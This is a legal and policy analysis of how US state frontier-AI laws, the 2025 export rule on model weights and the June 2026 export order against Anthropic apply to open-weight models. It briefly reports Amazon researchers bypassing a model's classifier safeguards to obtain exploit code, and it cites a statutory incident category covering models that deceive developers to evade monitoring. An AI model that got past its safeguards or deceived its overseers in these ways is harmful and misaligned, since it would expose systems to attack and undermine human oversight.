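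The revenue test adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, so a large company such as Meta could not avoid it by moving its open models into a subsidiary. But the release duties apply only to frontier models, so a large closed laboratory that publishes a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP has no release duties for that model under either law.

State frontier laws don't cover foreign developers whose models fall below the compute threshold. Suppose a foreign company with $5 billion in revenue publishes a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. EU law would presume that the model has systemic risk, since its training compute is five times the EU threshold. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the company would not even be a frontier developer, however capable the model was. Moonshot is probably in this position with Kimi K3.1 Pro, although outside estimates of Chinese developers' compute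 are rough.

Foreign developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP are not formally exempt. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and a downloaded model running on a computer in Manhattan arguably qualifies. But it would be much harder to collect a penalty from a developer with no staff or assets in the United States.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

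Both laws add the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the compute for the original training run. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model tries tasks and the developer rewards good results. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the main run and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is

8 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

and the model is over the line.

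The rule is harder to apply when someone fine-tunes another company's open weights. The new model's compute total seems to include the original training run, so even a lightly retrained frontier model would count as a new frontier model. But a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, a firm that uses 10²² FLOP for retraining is not a frontier developer, even if the original model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise concludes that the RAISE Act does not cover companies that only host, license or build applications on other developers' models.

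People who modify open models therefore have much more freedom under SB 53 than under SB 1047 or the EU's guidelines. If the original model was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the EU's one-third test makes a modifier responsible for the new version after using more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure was 3 × 10²⁵ under SB 1047 and appears to be more than 10²⁶ under SB 53.

This reading leaves a gap when two companies share the work. Suppose one publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another downloads it and adds 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Training the finished model took 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither company used 10²⁶ by itself, so neither is a frontier developer. A closed laboratory that did both stages would be a frontier developer. A California court might close the gap by counting the original run towards the second company's total, since the definition of a frontier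 developer refers back to the counting rule and SB 53 includes an instruction to construe it liberally.

Distillation leaves a larger gap. The first RAISE text had a clause that could cover models made by distilling a frontier model, even if their own training compute was below 10²⁶ FLOP. The rewrite repealed the whole article, including that clause, and its new definition of a frontier model refers only to compute. SB 53 has no distillation clause either.

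If a developer trains a new model from scratch with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the answers of a teacher model that took 3 × 10²⁶, the teacher's compute does not seem to count, because the developer has not modified the teacher. The new model would then be at a twentieth of the threshold, even if it has learned many of the teacher's abilities. The EU can partly address this because the European Commission can designate a capable model below its threshold. SB 53 once had similar flexibility, but California's legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers.

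### Which duties fit an open release

A developer of open-weight models that is large enough to face the full duties could meet most of them. The safety framework mainly concerns decisions before release, and SB 53 lets the developer choose its own tests and limits. A sensible framework for open weights would require testing the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. The developer must follow the framework it writes, so it should not promise to monitor how people use the model or to withdraw it if something goes wrong.

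The transparency report is even easier, because open developers usually publish a model card (a document describing the model), and both laws accept this if it contains the required information. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Publishing the weights does not change this last duty, which concerns the company's own use of its models.

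The framework only has to cover how the developer secures "unreleased" weights, so the duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. The same is true under the EU's Code of Practice.

The incident-reporting rules fit open-weight models less well. The deadlines depend on when the developer learns of an incident, so an open developer that hears of one six months after it happens does not break the law by reporting it then. Neither law requires the developer to look for incidents among people who run the model themselves. New York's short deadline therefore speeds up reports mainly from developers that can see how people use their models.

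The definition of an incident also assumes that the developer controls the model. One category is unauthorised access to the weights, or unauthorised modification or copying of them, that leads to death or injury. If the licence lets anyone download and modify the model, little of this activity would be unauthorised. Another category is a model that deceives its frontier developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a hospital runs an open model that deceives the hospital's staff in the same way, the category doesn't apply, because the hospital is not the frontier developer.

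The reporting rules still apply to open models in some cases. An attack that used a frontier model's published weights and killed more than 50 people would fall under a third category, harm from a catastrophic risk. If the attacker had retrained the weights first, the developer might argue that the modified model was no longer one of "its" frontier models. The laws do not settle this. SB 1047 would have been clearer because it explicitly addressed derivatives.

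Illinois's audit should be feasible for an open developer. Auditors can examine the developer's tests, records and release decisions as they would at a closed company, and outside experts can check some of the results by downloading the model. An audit is much less useful after publication, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The earlier version of California's SB 53 also included audits, starting in 2030, but the legislature dropped them. WilmerHale reports that in 2026 California set up a framework for state-recognised AI auditors through two other bills, AB 1405 and SB 813.

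### What open-source developers won in California in 2026

Open developers do have some influence in state politics. In 2026 they won changes to two California bills, neither of which addressed catastrophic risk.

The more relevant bill was SB 1000, which amended California's AI Transparency Act. That law requires developers of image, video and audio generators to embed a hidden mark in the output so that people can check whether AI made it. Under the original version, *SB 942*, a developer that licensed its generator to others had to revoke the licence within 96 hours if it knew that the licensee had removed the generator's ability to add the mark.

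The code-sharing site GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in campaigning against the revocation rule. They argued that open licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can build on a project without fear of losing permission. They also said revocation was unnecessary because the law already applied directly to anyone who modified a generator and offered it to the public. They asked California to let developers instead tell users in the documentation what the law requires.

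The Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), a charity that supports free software, disputed the companies' claim about a conflict with open-source licences in a template letter it published for people to send to their senators.

The coalition got much of what it wanted. By June, the bill's authors had limited the duty to "identifiable" licensees and made clear that developers need not monitor or investigate what licensees do, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The final version, in force since 30 September 2026, also dropped compulsory revocation. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the new procedure:

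- the developer tells licensees about their duties when it licenses the generator;
- if it learns that an identifiable licensee has broken the marking function, it has 72 hours either to end the licence or to notify the licensee;
- a notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the generator or stop using and offering it, and must report what it did;
- if the licensee does neither or fails to report, the developer informs the attorney general.

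The developer only has to act on what it knows, so for someone who downloads the weights anonymously, the requirement is little more than a notice in the licence. This suits open-weight models better than SB 1047's duties on derivatives, but an anonymous user who removes the mark will usually go unnoticed.

SB 1000 also extended the law from generators with more than a million monthly users to any generator publicly accessible in California. Small open projects that were previously exempt may now have to embed the mark and provide a tool for checking it, although they can use someone else's tool. The mark must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. This standard is hard for open generators to meet because users can often delete the part of the program that adds the mark.

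The other bill, AB 1856, takes a different approach, though it is not an AI law. A 2025 law requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to apps. Volunteers who maintain versions of Linux, an open-source operating system, often have no user accounts or central service that could do this. AB 1856 excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Both houses passed it with no votes against in late August 2026, according to CyberInsider.

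AB 1856 contains an express exemption with a simple licence test, whereas SB 1000 keeps open developers inside the law and adjusts their duties. Techdirt's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) explains that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, welcomed the exemption but opposed AB 1856 because it expanded the age-checking scheme. Slater concludes that openness should not excuse developers from regulation, but that their duties should match what they know and control.

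These changes did not alter SB 53. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must consider the views of the open-source community and whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers. Only the legislature can act on the department's recommendations.

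## The 2025 US AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of the weights of the largest closed models. The rule was the first American export control on model weights, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe. It expressly exempted open-weight models, whereas many open developers fall outside the state laws that followed only because they don't meet those laws' thresholds. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply.

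### Items, licences and recipients

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Each entry on its list of controlled items has a code and lists the destinations that require a licence. A company that wants to send a listed item to one of those destinations applies to BIS, naming the recipient. BIS normally approves applications reviewed under a "presumption of approval" and refuses those reviewed under a "presumption of denial". A company that meets the conditions of a licence exception can export the item without applying.

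Emailing a file to another country is an export, just as shipping goods there is. The regulations also cover sending an item from one foreign country to another and some transfers within a foreign country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The diffusion rule waived the licence requirement for sharing it with permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a favoured country, since AI laboratories might otherwise have needed licences for many of their engineers.

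BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere and capped the computing power that most countries could import. It also created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for model weights.

### What 4E091 controlled

The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, counting the compute used for fine-tuning. The full text is in *The Commerce Control List* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. BIS used training compute as a rough measure of capability. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controls on them would have been ineffective.

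4E091 also addressed distillation, unlike California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If more than a tenth of a model's training compute was used to train on unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the compute used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the compute used to train it.

The distilled model in the earlier state-law example took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and learned from a teacher that took 3 × 10²⁶. If the teacher was closed and its answers unpublished, the new model's total under 4E091 would have been at least

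3 × 10²⁶ + 5 × 10²⁴ = 3.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

well over the line. If the teacher's weights were public, the developer would have left out the 3 × 10²⁶, and the total would probably have stayed below 10²⁶.

The licence requirement applied worldwide. BIS argued that weights are unusually easy to divert, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly, and that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. It therefore adopted a presumption of denial for recipients based outside the United States and 18 favoured countries. These included Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU states, but not Poland, India or Singapore.

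Companies based in a favoured country could receive the weights under a licence exception and store them in that country or most others, but not in Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The exception required a highly secure facility with vetted staff, machines used only for the weights, and limits on how fast data could leave those machines. The rule set January 2026 as the start date for these security requirements.

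For an American laboratory with a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the rule would have worked like this:

| What the laboratory does with the model | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Stores the weights on its own secure servers in Kenya | Licence exception |
| Sends the weights to a Japanese company's secure servers in Tokyo | Licence exception |
| Sends the weights to a Polish company in Warsaw | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
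| Sends the weights to a Chinese company in Beijing | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Sells the Polish company access over the internet | No new restriction |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | No licence needed |

The rule restricted where model weights could be sent, but BIS deliberately did not restrict online access, so that people elsewhere could still use the models. The rule therefore had a limited effect on closed laboratories, which mostly sell access and rarely transfer weights.

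### Weights made abroad with American chips

BIS also applied the control to weights that had never been in the United States. It used a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to things made abroad with American technology. Weights trained in a foreign data centre fell under 4E091 if its advanced chips or servers were subject to American controls. BIS had found that many foreign developers of advanced models relied on such equipment.

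A company based in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model there with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on American chips would have needed an American licence to copy the weights to its own servers in Singapore, and BIS would normally have refused it. Some further training on other chips would not have lifted the control. A French company could have made the same transfer under the licence exception if the Singapore facility was secure enough.

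BIS also warned cloud companies about customers with parent companies outside the favoured countries. If such a customer rented computing power to train a model covered by 4E091, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. A cloud company that didn't ask risked helping to break the law.

### The published exclusion

American export law mostly does not apply to information that is already public. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the export regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a public website. China's 2026 draft controls on model weights contain a similar exclusion.

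4E091 repeated the principle for weights, and the rule's security guidelines for data centres stated that they did not prevent intentional publication. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet released with the rule, also said the rule would not inhibit the publication of open weights "in any way".

This test is easier to pass than the EU's test for open-source models, because it requires only that people be allowed to pass the material on. A licence that lets anyone share the weights but requires large businesses to pay would probably qualify, although it would fail the EU's test. A licence that bans redistribution would probably fail both tests. Release through a download page where the developer chooses who gets the file might also fail both.

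Weights are still secret just before the developer uploads them, which raises the question of whether the upload itself needs a licence. Older official guidance, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001), resolved this for scientific papers by also excluding technology "made public by the transaction in question". It allowed a researcher to send an unpublished paper to a foreign journal for review. By that reasoning, a developer could upload weights to a public site abroad without a licence. Storing them abroad for six months before release would be harder to justify.

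The exclusion for published material has exceptions. The regulations still cover some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a firearm. Commerce can therefore write rules that cover public files, and in 2025 it could have tried to add open weights to these exceptions, though free-speech law might limit its power to require a licence to publish.

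The rule also let a company download a published model, train it further and keep the result closed without bringing it under 4E091, as long as the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or 25% of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. BIS's explanation of the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, which looks like an error, since a quarter of 10²⁶ is 2.5 × 10²⁵.

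### Commerce's reasons for leaving open models out

BIS gave several reasons for the exemption. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because closed laboratories had better methods that they kept secret.

BIS then weighed the benefits of open weights against the risks. Open weights let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products that need expertise the leading laboratories lack. BIS gave the example of translation software, where small firms had built many of the best foreign-language applications on open models. Governments and independent researchers could also examine open models for dangers. A closed model's weights were available only to its developer,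 companies that negotiated access, and anyone who stole them.

BIS concluded that the benefits of unlicensed publication outweighed the risks "for now". It said the government would keep monitoring open models and consider what to do if the risks grew.

These reasons justified leaving alone the open models that existed in January 2025, but they are a weaker basis for exempting a much larger open model in advance. According to BIS, no open model had yet reached 10²⁶ FLOP, so the exemption made no difference to any known model. It would have mattered only once someone published a model above that threshold, and BIS could then no longer have relied on the absence of such models. The rule had no mechanism for reviewing a large model before its developer published it, so BIS would have had to notice the danger and amend the regulations before the release.

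The exemption also fits awkwardly with the reasons for controlling closed weights. BIS wanted a presumption of denial because even one leak to a terrorist group could be extremely dangerous. Publishing the same weights would make them available to every terrorist group with enough computing power. BIS could answer that publication brings benefits that theft does not, but those benefits depend on what a particular model can do, which nobody had to assess before publishing it.

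### The floating threshold

Open releases also affected how the rule treated closed models. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download, so 4E091 did not control closed models trained with less compute than needed to match the best published model. The EU's Code of Practice relaxes its security requirements on similar grounds.

In effect, the threshold for closed models was

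threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ FLOP and C,

where C is the compute needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model, using the most efficient published methods. An average of widely used benchmarks decided which models were equally capable. A developer could work out its own position from guidance published by BIS or technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS for a ruling.

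Suppose an American company has a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No open model comes near it, so the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the company needs a licence to send the weights to Warsaw. Another developer then publishes a more capable model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that developer used the best published methods, C is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold rises to the same figure. The closed model is now below the threshold, so the company can send its weights there without a licence under 4E091.

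The open model's own training compute does not settle the matter, however. Its developer may have trained it wastefully, in which case others could match it with less compute. Or it may have used secret methods, in which case others would need more. The outcomes differ for the closed model at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and for a larger one at 4 × 10²⁶:

| Compute needed to match the open model with published methods | Closed model at 2 × 10²⁶ | Closed model at 4 × 10²⁶ |
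|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | Free | Controlled |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Free | Free |

An open model could therefore raise the threshold even if its developer had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Moonshot, a Chinese company, probably used less than that for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But if other developers would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match the model with published methods, its release would have raised the threshold to that level, relaxing American controls on American laboratories without any decision by BIS.

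The threshold could rise, but 4E091 specified that it should not fall as training methods improved, so that exporters could rely on it. If better methods later halved the compute needed to match the open model, the threshold in the example would still be 3 × 10²⁶.

BIS described the exempt closed models as less powerful than the best open model, but the test in 4E091 compared training compute. BIS also said that closed laboratories had secret methods for getting more capability from the same compute. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore be more capable than the best open model, and worth stealing, but still be exempt from control.

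The other problem is that averaging benchmarks can hide differences in specific areas. A developer might remove dangerous biology from its training data and publish an open model that is excellent at programming and mathematics. A closed model trained with less compute might know much more about pathogens. Publishing the open model would free the closed one from export controls, even though the open model was no substitute for it in the area that worried BIS.

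### Publishing to escape the licence

A developer that could not get a licence to export its model's weights could publish them instead. BIS would normally have refused to let the laboratory in the earlier example give its weights to the company in Warsaw, but the laboratory could have published them for everyone, including that company and the Chinese one in Beijing. Publishing was therefore the easiest way to comply with the rule, even though it would put the weights within reach of every group BIS feared.

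Most closed laboratories would have lost more than they gained by publishing their weights to avoid needing a licence to export them to countries such as Poland. They had spent a great deal on their models, and publishing the weights would let competitors sell access to them. They also had little need for a licence, because they could still sell access worldwide and keep the weights on their own secure servers in most countries.

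The incentive would have been stronger for a developer based outside the favoured countries. The Abu Dhabi company could not use the licence exception, so it might have been unable to run its closed model on its own servers abroad. If it earned most of its money from data centres or consulting, it would have lost little by publishing the weights, which would have removed the restriction completely. The incentive might also have swayed a company that was undecided about open release.

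A laboratory could also have published one model to remove the controls on another. Suppose it was about to retire a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had a newer, better one that took only 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP because its methods had improved. If publishing the old model made it the most advanced published model, and others would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, the laboratory could then export the new one without a licence under 4E091. Competitors with closed models below 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would also benefit, so each laboratory might prefer to wait for another to publish.

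Nobody can say how developers would have responded, because the government never enforced the rule.

### Does it help to control what is public?

The usual defence of the exclusion is that controlling public information achieves nothing. If anyone in the world can download a model, requiring a licence to send it to Poland only burdens people who obey the law. BIS (2011) used this argument when it stopped controlling certain publicly available encryption software, reasoning that any user can download it.

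This argument is convincing for weights that are already public, and largely convincing for closed models that really are worse than a public one. It does not justify letting a developer publish weights without review, because the weights are secret until then and a licence requirement could still keep them from people who would misuse them.

BIS's 2011 argument also assumed that no regulation restricted people from making the encryption software public, which was true under the law at the time. BIS could not assume the same about AI weights in 2025, because it was deciding whether to restrict their publication. Its case for exempting new releases therefore depends on its judgement that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks.

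Requiring a license to publish weights would not have stopped a foreign developer that ignored American law. The foreign direct product rule would have given the United States a legal claim over weights trained on American chips, but no practical way to delete copies from servers in China. BIS expected foreign developers to keep releasing stronger models, so it saw no point in controlling models behind the frontier.

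### Rescission and repeal

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. BIS complained in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Neither complaint concerned open weights. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised to formally repeal and replace it.

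The formal repeal took much longer, and 4E091 was still in the eCFR on 12 August 2026, fifteen months after the announcement. During that time the control on model weights remained law, but the government had said that it would not enforce it. Companies had to rely on an instruction to officials, which is easier to reverse than a repeal.

BIS has formally repealed the diffusion rule, according to an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The repeal appears to be part of an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Repealing the whole diffusion rule would also remove 4E091.

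The November rule does not seem to replace the weight control. BIS (2026) described it as covering chips, servers and remote access to them, and did not mention model weights. The government had already taken a narrower approach in June 2026, when it issued an export order against Anthropic, a closed developer.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule restores the earlier destination-based licence requirements for chips and adds five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, even if the data centre is outside China.

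These chip controls can affect open developers as much as closed ones. If Moonshot wanted to rent a large cluster of American chips in Malaysia to train its next model, the new requirement could stop it, even if it promised to publish the weights. The exclusion for published material covers technology and software, but not the hardware needed to train a model.

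## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide, and most customers could not use them again until July. This is the closest case to a government slowing down a single closed developer, and open-weight models stayed available throughout.

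### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking attempts. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

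Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that exposed minor flaws, all of them already known.

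Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic early on a Friday evening. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) first reported that the restrictions covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside the country. They also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans' access to the restricted models too, but kept its older models available.

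Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos without a licence. Fable remained unavailable. He reserved the right to change the requirements later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, without any published order.

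Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to major new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for testing, but these commitments bound only Anthropic.

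### A licence requirement for one company

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security, a legal news site. The diffusion rule had a compute threshold that any developer could check in advance. Lutnick's letter named two models and set no threshold, so other companies could not tell whether their own models might need a licence next.

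Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order was much broader and also covered civilians from other countries, such as Canada. The other ground is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in that statute (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

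The main legal dispute is whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export at all, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

- the weights, which fit export law best, although a control on them would affect only foreign employees and not customers;
- dangerous outputs, since the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack;
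- all access to the running model, which is what the order restricted and is the hardest to justify.

Commerce could defend a ban on all access as a precaution if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous outputs. That again depends on how serious Amazon's discovery was.

Commerce's record counts against the order. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law. The bill suggests that the House thought Commerce lacked power over remote access, although legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm an existing power.

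Commerce's best reply is that if a foreign laboratory can train a model on Claude's answers, a process called distillation, then access to those answers transfers some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but giving them the compiled program, the version a computer runs, does not. The regulations make this distinction even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from the compiled program.

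This comparison works for foreigners inside the United States. It helps Anthropic less with users abroad, because sending a compiled program out of the country is still an export. For those users, Anthropic can argue more simply that it sends them only answers and never the model.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

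### Why the same theory does not reach published weights

The military-intelligence regulation applies only to items subject to the export regulations. Published weights generally are not, because of the exclusion for published material, so a letter about them would have no effect. An American cloud company could therefore have kept running GLM 5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, for customers in Canada even if Commerce was right that access is an export. The Remote Access Security Act would not obviously change this, because it also covers remote access to items subject to the regulations.

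The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the same exclusion because Fable was already widely available. This seems doubtful because the exclusion depends on the public being free to download the model and pass it on. Millions of people could use Fable, but nobody could do that.

Commerce could in principle send a letter to an American developer before the developer publishes its weights, though the developer would argue that the upload counts as publication. Commerce would also have to act before the upload. It ordered Fable's suspension three days after release, which would have been too late for an open model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the same practical reason why open models have so far escaped export licensing.

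Whether this gap mattered in June depends on what open models could already do. Anthropic repeated Amazon's test with other models and found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot, could identify the same flaws and produce the same exploit code, as could two closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every model that Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. If this is right, the order withdrew a capability that anyone could get by downloading an open model. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the test covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried more about what else the model could do if someone found a broader bypass. The members of Congress asked Commerce whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

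### What users did while the models were off

Nobody seems to have published data tracking individual Fable customers through the shutdown. The best substitutes are business spending records and totals from marketplaces where developers can easily switch between models.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, uses daily data from one such marketplace, OpenRouter. The order came on the fourth day of the second week shown here.

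| Share of OpenRouter tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| All traffic, trillion tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The article concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost. The figures support this only weakly. DeepSeek lost 4.4 points between the first two weeks, mostly before the order, so changes of this size happen without any government action. Anthropic's volume was also only slightly lower in the last week of June than in the week of Fable's release. At about 5.6 trillion tokens, it was still above the 4.6 trillion of the week before the release.

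The zeros for GLM are also misleading, because the weekly shares apparently leave out an older model, GLM-5.1. The article's daily figures show that model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of all traffic.

The launch of GLM 5.2 explains the timing of the rise in GLM traffic better than the export order does. If users had rushed from Fable to GLM, traffic should have risen by Monday 15 June, the first working day after the shutdown, but GLM handled 50 billion tokens that day, less than usual. Traffic rose to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM 5.2, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, when it published the weights. Some of the people who tried GLM that week may still have been looking for a replacement for Fable.

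A second marketplace shows a larger move to open models, but over a longer period. Open-weight developers' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). These are monthly totals, so they don't separate usage before the order from usage after it. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, close to its April level. Open models were also popular on OpenRouter before the order. The investor Tunguz put them at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify in early June, and noted that their use jumps whenever new ones come out.

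Business spending moved even less. The payments company Ramp tracks the share of its AI-buying customers that pay for platforms offering many models, including open ones. That share rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July (Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026)). It was 5.8% in June (Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*), so it rose at about the same pace after the order as before. The measure is rough because these platforms also sell closed models. The share of American businesses in Ramp's data that paid for Anthropic's products rose 1.1 points from June to July, to 43.5% (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*).

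Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July.

Commentators described a much bigger shift than these numbers show. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls GLM 5.2 the market's reply to the order and says its timing was no coincidence. Z.ai may well have timed or marketed the release to exploit the shutdown, but it must already have trained the model. The paper also argues that customers worldwide lost trust in American AI. That loss could matter more than any change in June's traffic, but it would take longer to affect spending. By August, analysts and investors were telling Hammond that price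 and performance influenced customers' choice of model more than political uncertainty did.

In public statements, firms mostly asked for the models back. More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, urged the administration to lift the ban because it took the best tools away from defenders (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026)). This is some evidence that they considered the available alternatives worse, but it does not show what they used in the meantime.

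### A small test of substitution

Most customers had little reason to move to an open model. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few could have built much around it, and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. Vercel counted only 22 requests to Fable for every 100 to Opus 4.8 in Fable's first days. A month after Fable returned, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp.

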